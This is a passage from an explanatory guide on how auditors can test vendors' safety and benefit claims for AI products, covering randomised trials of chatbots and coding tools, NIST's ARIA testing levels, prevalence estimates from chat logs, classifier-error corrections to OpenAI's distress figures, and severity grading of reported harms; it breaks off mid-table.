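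The findings are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the month the paper appeared. On their web page about the study, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The data support these claims only for naming conditions with three models from 2024, not for chatbots in 2026 or for deciding where to seek care, where the groups did not differ significantly. A vendor would be equally wrong to dismiss the study because a new model scores well on exams, since the old models did too.

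### Trials with newer models

No similar trial of the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have appeared. The registry entry *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a larger trial, with 6,360 participants, that compared searching for health information with AI and with a conventional search engine. It finished in July 2025, so it also tested older models.

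In the most recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues tested a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on people with real appointments. The trial ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. Some participants used an agent that guided them through steps such as describing their symptoms and choosing questions for the doctor. The control group used the same model with only brief instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the agent and answered a survey felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading also rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive.

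Both groups used Gemini, so the trial supports a claim that the structured steps help, but not a claim that using Gemini is better than writing a list of questions on paper. Feeling prepared also doesn't guarantee a better appointment. The researchers sent a follow-up survey after 14 days, but received answers about only 95 conversations, 22 of them from the control group.

The larger concern is that the final analysis included only 802 (13%) of the 5,960 people Google randomly assigned. Only 1,656 people started a conversation, and the researchers excluded conversations that were empty, had nothing to do with health or began outside the intended part of the app. They kept 725 of the agent's 1,579 conversations (46%) but only 141 of the control group's 378 (37%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Since these exclusions depended on what people did after assignment, the remaining groups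 may no longer be comparable. The clinicians also read only conversations in which the participant had finished preparing, although about 42% had not.

The clinicians' scores and the patients' scores were not significantly correlated. User satisfaction is therefore not evidence that a vendor's medical content is good, and auditors cannot assume that content approved by doctors will help users.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, published in January 2026, included the comparison that Google's trial lacked. It assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. The chatbot took each user's medical history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.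 Patients who used it also found communication easier, which makes it less likely that the specialists were simply rushing. The consultation times don't show whether patients received better treatment.

### When individuals cannot be randomised

Some products affect everyone in a clinic or classroom, so an auditor cannot give them to one person and keep them from the next. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. A clinician who saw its advice about one patient would remember it when treating another, so the researchers randomised 103 clinicians instead of their patients, a design called a cluster-randomised trial.

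Grouping patients by clinician reduces the effective sample size, as repeated messages from one account do. With about 91 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.01 between results for patients of the same clinician would nearly halve it.

OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in an earlier study of 39,849 visits, in which doctors looked for errors in the records of each visit. Agweyu and colleagues also found that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the main outcome of their trial was whether treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

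The two groups of clinicians saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for this and for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The evidence therefore supports neither an advertisement that AI Consult helps patients recover nor a headline that it makes no difference to them. The claim about errors may still be accurate, but fewer errors in the records would not by themselves show that more patients recovered.

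How clinicians responded to the advice may help to explain the result. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. AI Consult would have scored well in an audit of the warnings alone, but that audit would not have shown how clinicians responded to them.

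Schools and hospitals often want every site to have a new product eventually. In that case an auditor can use staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge trial, in which chance decides the order. Suppose 30 schools are to adopt Tern in three groups, and their average maths mark in January, before any of them has it, is 60. In February the first ten schools start using Tern and their average rises to 66. A simple comparison of before and after would credit Tern with six points. But the average also rises to 63 in the 20 schools still waiting, perhaps because exams are near, so the estimated effect is

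(66 − 60) − (63 − 60) = 3 points.

The second group starts in March, which gives another comparison. The method works less well if pupils in the waiting schools already use Tern at home, or if the vendor updates Tern in February, so that later schools receive a different product.

A field pilot with no comparison group cannot measure an effect, but it is worth running before a trial. It can show that half the parents never finish linking their accounts or that teachers turn the product off, and either problem would ruin the trial.

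### Feeling faster and being faster

Vendors often claim that office assistants and coding tools save time, and may support the claim with users' opinions, as Microsoft did for Copilot. METR's trial shows how far such opinions can be from measured results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

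Randomising tasks instead of people let each programmer serve as their own comparison. Fixing the tasks beforehand also mattered, because AI can make programmers write longer code or split one job into several. A trial that counted lines of code or completed jobs could then show a gain even if nobody finished sooner.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

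The slowdown finding is now dated. It came from experts working on code they knew extremely well with tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other settings or later models. The lasting lesson is that people who had just done the work could not tell whether a tool had sped it up. Users' estimates therefore cannot replace timing the work, though the result does not show that users always overestimate the benefit.

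To update the result, METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the original programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

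Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks where "AI can finish things in just 2 hours" but which would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work.

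This bias can hide a time saving completely. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, even a perfectly run trial will show no saving.

The same problem will affect trials of any product that people have come to depend on, and each solution has a drawback. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which are expensive, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which makes the work less realistic. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join. Programmers also find it hard to record their time when they work on something else while an AI agent runs. Whichever design auditors choose, they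 should report how many people declined to take part and why.

### Chatbots and loneliness

A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mixed random and non-random comparisons. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

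By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers randomly assigned other parts of the trial, but not how long people used the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the trial does not prove campaigners' claims that heavy use causes loneliness.

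With time of use held equal, people with either voice were less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. If longer use makes people lonelier, holding time equal leaves out the harm a voice does by making people talk for longer. To learn what happens when a company adds a voice to its product, an auditor should first compare the groups as assigned, without adjusting for anything the voice could have changed.

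A separate trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), supplied the missing comparison by assigning people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Both groups had a daily task and lived through the same season, so neither the routine nor the time of year could explain a difference between them. The researchers checked every day that participants had done their task and asked four weeks after the study whether they were still doing it.

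Three or four weeks may be too short for a friendship to fade or a dependence to form, but longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and approached them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. The app would look safer than it is if people who had become miserable were less likely to respond, and more harmful than it is if contented users were. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it rests on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check. The study also didn't assign anyone to use Character.AI, so the link it found between companionship and lower well-being could have other causes.

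### NIST's three levels of testing

The US laboratory NIST, whose tests contradicted IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias, has tried to combine tests of models with tests with users. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm a product's claimed capabilities. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the product break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

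*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around a person's diet or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for serious risks. A chatbot that reveals an ending, for example, might also reveal private information. Trained assessors labelled 508 conversations, and the people in the red-teaming and field tests answered questionnaires.

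NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. These are the example scores for three of the applications, which NIST says should not be compared with one another:

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
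| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example the overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores, and a different level was worst each time. An auditor who ran only the fixed prompts would have thought the television guide much less risky than its field test suggested. But the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. A buyer who saw only that score would not know that people who planned real meals with it had far fewer problems.

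The assessors and the users also disagreed and, as in Google's trial, expert opinion and user opinion were poor substitutes for each other. In the field test of the meal planner, the risk score was 3.56 from the assessors' labels and 2.03 from the users' questionnaires. For the television guide, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from the assessors.

NIST expects field testing to show whether, how often and for whom a product contributed to a good or bad impact. The pilot could not show this, because its field test had no comparison group using a recipe book or a search engine, and users reported how likely they were to cook the meal, not whether they had cooked it or whether it had made them ill. The pilot is therefore better evidence about output and users' intentions than about outcomes. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA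 is not a certification programme, so a vendor cannot use a good score as a seal of approval.

### When harm is the outcome

No ethics committee would let an auditor assign half of a group of suicidal teenagers to a version of Tern with its alerts switched off. Researchers usually avoid such dangers by studying imaginary problems, as Bean and colleagues did, or by leaving out vulnerable people. Tan and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a known mental health disorder. These precautions are sensible, but they leave trials with the least evidence about the people whom safety claims mainly concern.

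An auditor can still run some trials ethically. If nobody knows whether a new version of the alerts works better than the current one, the auditor can assign each family to one of the two, so that no teenager loses an existing protection. Independent monitors should watch the results and stop the trial if one group does clearly worse. The auditor could also test only whether parents open the alerts, by sending practice ones to parents who have agreed to receive them at unannounced times. Comparing two wordings would show which one more parents open within ten minutes. This test would not show how parents respond to a real emergency, but it could show that most of them never see the message.

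Rare harms are hard to study for statistical as well as ethical reasons. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, far too few to tell whether the tool made any difference. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Results that expire

By the time a trial appears in print, the product has usually changed:

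| Trial | Product or model | Data collected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | AI Consult | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | November 2025 to May 2026 | October 2026 |

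According to iAfrica, AI Consult ran on GPT-4o in the earlier study that OpenAI cites, so a clinic that buys a version built on a newer model cannot assume it has the same benefits or faults as the one studied. Vendors can advertise good results from an old version while dismissing bad ones because the version is old. An auditor can ask a vendor to treat good and bad results from old versions the same way.

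Some findings from a trial stay true after its percentages are out of date. The finding that people leave out symptoms, for example, will probably hold for the next chatbot too, because it is about how people behave. The next chatbot may differ in whether it asks for the missing details. An auditor can check this in an afternoon with scripted messages before deciding whether a new trial is worth the cost.

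To keep their evidence current, vendors could leave a small, random share of users on the previous version for a few weeks after each update and compare the two groups' outcomes. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and data, so outsiders who can pay participants can repeat the study with a current model, adding some new scenarios in case developers have trained on the old ones.

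## Estimating from logs how often something happens

A scripted test measures how a product handles a dangerous conversation, but not how common such conversations are. Most trials are too small to contain many of them. To estimate their prevalence, an auditor needs records of real conversations. These can come from vendors' logs, summaries of logs that hide the text, users who donate their histories, or public collections. Each source leaves out some users, so an estimate applies only to the users it includes.

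### Vendors' logs and summaries

The largest samples come from vendors. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), most of whose researchers worked at OpenAI, used one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details, a language model sorted the messages by topic, and none of the researchers read them. Only 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share would be about 50 million a day.

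The researchers excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, had given an age under 18 or were not logged in. These exclusions matter little for a study of everyday use, but they could bias a study of harm, because someone who writes about suicide may delete the conversation afterwards. Nobody could use such a sample to test a claim about teenagers, such as Tern's promise to alert their parents.

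Privacy rules also limit what researchers can report. Chatterji and colleagues published no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot's logs, Microsoft researchers published only totals that covered more than 200 users. If a problem affects 0.15% of users, a sample needs about 67,000 people to include 100 who have it.

*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that uses an AI assistant to summarise patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It estimated that about 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and 0.3% involved a severely vulnerable user. The first figure counts conversations that could mislead someone, not people who came to believe something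 false. The study also found cases of actual distortion, but says its estimates of how often this happened are probably too low.

These rates depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about technical subjects such as software, where the study found minimal risk. If we treat that risk as zero, the rate of severe distortion potential in the other conversations is about 0.13%. A chatbot that behaved the same way but had few programmers among its users would therefore have a higher overall rate.

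According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Anthropic presented a pilot programme in August 2026 that lets outside researchers study Claude's usage data with this tool. The company's privacy auditors could not re-identify any users, though *CLIOPATRA* argues that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. Another drawback is that an auditor who can read only the summaries cannot check whether the AI labelled the conversations correctly.

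### Donated and public conversations

Outside researchers can read conversations that users donate. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. The researchers found them through Clickworker, a crowdsourcing website whose members may use ChatGPT differently from other people in those countries.

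Entry requirements and filters narrow such samples further. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) kept 1,057 people from the same panel after excluding, among others, anyone who had sent ten or fewer messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who had used their right of access under European data protection law. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the study provides no evidence about someone who tried ChatGPT once during a crisis.

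Complete chat histories are better evidence of how often something happens than excerpts are. The 36 American undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) handed over their complete histories, which gave them less chance to leave out embarrassing conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started from 553 Replika and Character.AI transcripts that users had picked themselves. The researchers then removed short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145.

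People who donate their conversations also differ from people who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 Character.AI users who donated with others who did not. Donors had used chatbots for longer, revealed more about themselves and were more often single, and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. Such differences can distort a rate. If 5% of users are distressed and they are twice as likely to donate as other users, 9.5% of donors will be distressed. If they are half as likely to donate, 2.6% of donors will be. The researchers applied a statistical correction, which has the same weakness as corrections for dropout.

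Some collections of logs have no denominator. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some came through a support organisation or journalists, and the researchers excluded logs that contained no sign of delusions. A critic could use these logs to study how such conversations develop, but not to estimate how many users become deluded.

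Even the large donation studies are too small to measure rare events. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a panel of 1,252 would contain about two of them. Finding none would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.24%, by the rule of three.

Public collections of chat logs are easy to obtain and let others repeat an analysis. WildChat, for example, contains conversations that a chatbot's users agreed to have published. But people with something painful to discuss may avoid a chatbot that publishes what they type.

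People who donate their AI conversations can consent only for themselves, but those conversations often describe friends, patients or children. Because removing names is not enough to protect them, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends restricting access and keeping as little data as possible. Good consent forms also explain less obvious risks. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers told donors that the study would examine what AI systems could infer about them. Donors are often paid, which need not undermine consent if they know what they are selling. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid people who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, and the researchers received copies without direct identifiers.

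### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published some of the most widely quoted figures from any vendor's logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these initial estimates:

| Signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
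| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The newsletter Platformer multiplied OpenAI's percentages of users by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. It got 1.2 million people whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves, and 560,000 whose conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania. The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI was counting possible signs in text, not diagnoses. The groups also overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

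The first row uses a different definition in each column. If a user only hints at suicide, their messages count towards the 0.05% of messages, but they don't count towards the 0.15% of users. Even a perfect classifier using OpenAI's definition for users would therefore miss some suicidal users.

The weekly rate also doesn't determine how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure is 0.15% if the same users show these signs every week, but about 7.5% (1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52) if each user has an independent 0.15% chance every week. OpenAI could narrow this range by reporting how many of the users flagged in one week are flagged again in later weeks.

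### Correcting for classifier error

A classifier flags some people wrongly and misses others, so the share it flags is not the true prevalence. If *f* is the flagged share, *p* the true prevalence, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

*f* = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

The first term is the true cases it catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

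This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users really do show signs of suicidal planning, and that a classifier has 90% recall and 99.8% specificity:

| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
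| Flagged | 1,350 | 1,997 | 3,347 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 996,503 | 996,653 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.33% of users, more than twice the true prevalence, and its precision is only about 40%. The formula recovers the right answer:

*p* = (0.00335 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.15%.

But it does so only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly. With the same flagged share, different assumptions give very different estimates:

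| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.26% |
| 99.8% (correct) | 0.15% |
| 99.7% | 0.04% |
| 99.6% | Below zero |

An error in recall does much less damage. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a huge number of labels. If experts read the conversations of 5,000 users without signs of suicidal planning and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged ten, its measured specificity would be 99.8%. But the Wilson interval runs from about 99.63% to 99.89%, so the true prevalence could be between zero and 0.25%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used AI to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, warns that the correction becomes meaningless when prevalence is near one in a thousand. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an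 initial search had picked out, 78% of which were true cases.

An auditor can do something similar with chatbot users. If the auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 flagged users and finds that 40% show real signs, the classifier's precision is 40%, give or take three points. Since the classifier flags 0.33% of users, at least about 0.13% of all users show real signs. The auditor then has to estimate how many the classifier missed. If experts read the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and find no cases, up to 0.1% of unflagged users could still be cases, so the total is roughly between 0.13% and 0.24%. Drawing more of the unflagged sample from users who nearly triggered a flag would help, as long as the auditor weights each user correctly.

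The labelled examples must also resemble the conversations that the estimate covers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing both by the same random procedure, because error rates measured on examples chosen for convenience can make the correction wrong. Chatterji and colleagues protected ChatGPT users' privacy by checking their topic classifiers against human judgements of public conversations from WildChat. This is probably good enough for common topics, but a classifier for suicidal planning might make different mistakes on private conversations than on public ones.

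The formula is also unstable if the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when recall + specificity − 1 is small, the correction magnifies any error in the other figures. Low recall can also hide a product's problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI agent's work and flagged nothing on one part of the data. If a vendor reports zero incidents from such a tool, that gives almost no information about the true rate.

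Recall and specificity must also apply to the same unit as the prevalence. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent an average of about 26 messages a week. If everyone sends 26, even a classifier with a specificity of 99.99% per message, which wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, will wrongly flag about 0.26% of users each week. That is more than the 0.15% OpenAI reported.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It does not give its false positive or false negative rate, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for these errors. If that figure is the raw flagged share, a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would make the true prevalence 0.06%, or about 450,000 people. A recall of 50% and a specificity of 99.99% would make it 0.28%, or about 2.2 million. Since the true figure could be higher or lower than the published one,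 campaigners who call the published figure a minimum and defenders who attribute it to false alarms are both guessing.

### "65 to 80% fewer"

OpenAI also announced that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies" by 65% to 80%. A taxonomy here is a detailed guide to what OpenAI considers good and bad responses. The company supported the claim with several comparisons, which used different baselines:

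| Comparison | Older model | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real use | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians grading difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer | 39% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | 61% fewer | 89% fewer | 94% fewer |

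The last row is calculated from OpenAI's scores. For suicide and self-harm, for example, compliant responses rose from 77% to 91%, so non-compliant ones fell from 23% to 9%. The system card addendum that OpenAI published the same day instead measures whether a response contained content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Failures by that measure on difficult cases fell by 47% for suicidal or self-harming intent and by 44% for requests for instructions. A reader could therefore quote a figure as low as 44% or as high as 65% for roughly the same improvement.

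The baselines are hard to reconcile. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's scripted test found more harmful replies from GPT-5. If the October update then removed another 65%, about 0.75 × 0.35 = 26% of GPT-4o's failures would remain, a reduction of 74%. The clinicians found a reduction of 39%. Both figures can be true, because the clinicians graded deliberately difficult conversations and may have applied a different standard. For the same reasons, the figures should not be combined, and the clinicians' review does not confirm the 65%.

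OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to measure it. A model trained to follow a taxonomy will usually score better against it, whether or not the taxonomy describes what helps people. The clinicians' judgement is a more independent check, although OpenAI recruited them and some of the clinicians who supported the work had also written ideal answers.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. How good that is depends on how often they called a response undesirable. If each did so half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each did so only 20% of the time, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. Random grading errors tend to hide a difference, so the real reduction by the clinicians' standards could be larger than they measured. The disagreement therefore does not mean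 that OpenAI exaggerated the improvement.

OpenAI also left out the starting rate in real use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad reply. For suicide and self-harm, the company credits the 65% to both the improved model and additional safeguards, so readers can't tell from the figure how much each contributed.

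All these comparisons concern the chatbot's responses. A response that complies with the taxonomy might suggest a helpline, but the count does not record whether the user rang it. OpenAI published no estimate of how many users suffered less harm, and the comparisons don't establish whether using the chatbot causes or relieves distress. ChatGPT's responses did come closer to what OpenAI wanted, by a large margin on the company's own measures and a smaller one in the judgement of its clinicians.

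### OpenAI's later updates

OpenAI's main updates on this work have not repeated the prevalence estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. By October, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion users in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Multiplying that number by the old 0.15% would assume that a year of changes to ChatGPT and its users had not affected the rate.

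In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests where the danger emerged across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These were internal tests built to imitate high-risk cases. The post does not give the starting rates, but a rate that rose by half without passing 100% must have started at two-thirds or lower, so ChatGPT had been giving the intended response in at most two-thirds of the long test conversations. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported "over 95% reliability" in longer conversations about self-harm. The tests were probably different, but a parent who read only the earlier post had no reason to expect such a low rate.

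In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers' use. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. OpenAI cited this as a sign that its measures were working. But if, for example, 40% would have stopped in that time anyway, the reminder caused fewer than one in ten of those who saw it to stop. OpenAI could estimate how many would have stopped anyway by withholding the reminder from a small random share of eligible conversations.

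### What an outside check would need

To check a figure like the 0.15%, an auditor should first draw a random sample from everyone who used the product in a given week. The sample should include users the classifier did not flag and, as far as the law allows, groups that are usually excluded, such as teenagers and people who were not logged in. The vendor should also report how many people each exclusion removed.

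Clinicians would then label the conversations without knowing whether the classifier had flagged them, which model had replied or whether they came from before or after an update. As with scripted tests, at least two should label each difficult case, and the auditor should publish their kappa. Asking the sampled users for permission would respect their privacy, but refusals would introduce the same bias as in donation studies. Letting approved clinicians read the text in a secure data room is probably the better compromise.

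The definitions must stay fixed for the results to show a trend. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its taxonomies and tools will change. A vendor that improves a definition can apply both the old and new versions to the same conversations for a few months. If the old version finds 0.15% and the new one 0.10%, readers will know that the new definition alone lowers the figure by a third.

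Publishing the results regularly makes it harder for a vendor to report only the good months. OpenAI already does this for ordinary use. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers each month from July 2024 to September 2026, and the accompanying guide includes the exact instructions for the classifiers. The series covers topics and demographics but not harms. The guide describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults. At the rates OpenAI reported in 2025, a sample that size would include about 50 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and ten with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to follow a trend.

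A useful series of harm estimates would need a far larger sample. Even with perfect labels, detecting a fall in weekly prevalence from 0.15% to 0.12% would take about 235,000 users in each period. Only the vendor has data on that many users. With so many, a classifier would have to do most of the counting, and clinicians would have to check enough of its labels in each period to correct the total. Common Sense Media has also asked for figures on things that affect families more directly, including how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could calculate the delays from its records of alerts, but someone would have to look through conversations the system never flagged to count the missed alerts.

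## Counting and grading reported harms

Logs can show that a user seemed distressed, but they rarely show what happened afterwards. Evidence of that comes mostly from reports, such as complaints, posts, lawsuits and medical notes, in which someone links a harm to a product. Most people who are harmed never report it, and those who do are not a random sample. An auditor can still learn a lot from reports by coding them all under the same rules and not treating the count as a rate.

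### Defining a harm

A parent who writes "Tern harmed my son" could mean a wrong answer the night before a test or a stay in hospital. Before counting reports, the auditor should define what kind of harm counts, how severe it must be, how long it must last, who must be affected and what baseline to compare it with. One definition might be "A pupil aged 13 to 17 slept less than six hours a night for at least two weeks after starting to use Tern, having slept longer in the month before." Without the final clause, the auditor would also count pupils who already slept that little before using Tern. A pupil who meets the full definition may still have lost sleep for another reason, such as an approaching exam.

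Auditors need a separate rule for fear. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, distinguish harm, a setback that has already happened, from risk, the chance of one. But they also count serious anxiety about AI as a harm, even if the feared event never occurs. That is reasonable as long as the auditor records the anxiety itself as the harm. If a pupil is terrified that Tern will leak a private conversation, for example, the harm is distress, not a breach of privacy.

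### Grading severity

A severity scale works best when each grade refers to events that someone could check, because people disagree about words like "serious". Here is a possible scale for Tern:

| Grade | Effect on the person |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, although the product failed |
| 1 | Annoyance or upset lasting less than a day |
| 2 | Distress or loss lasting days, without outside help |
| 3 | Professional help, or weeks of disrupted school or work |
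| 4 | Hospital treatment or lasting injury |
| 5 | Death |

The auditor also needs coding rules for doubtful cases. Graders should rate the worst effect the report describes, not the worst they can imagine. They should mark a report "unknown" if it has too little detail to grade, because treating vague reports as mild would favour the vendor and assuming the worst would favour the critic. Rowe and colleagues recorded how severe each writer seemed to consider the harm. This is useful for understanding users, but an angry post about a bill can sound more severe than a calm account of a hospital stay.

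Suppose two graders sort 100 reports about Tern into three broader groups:

| | Grader B: mild | Grader B: serious | Grader B: grave |
|---|---|---|---|
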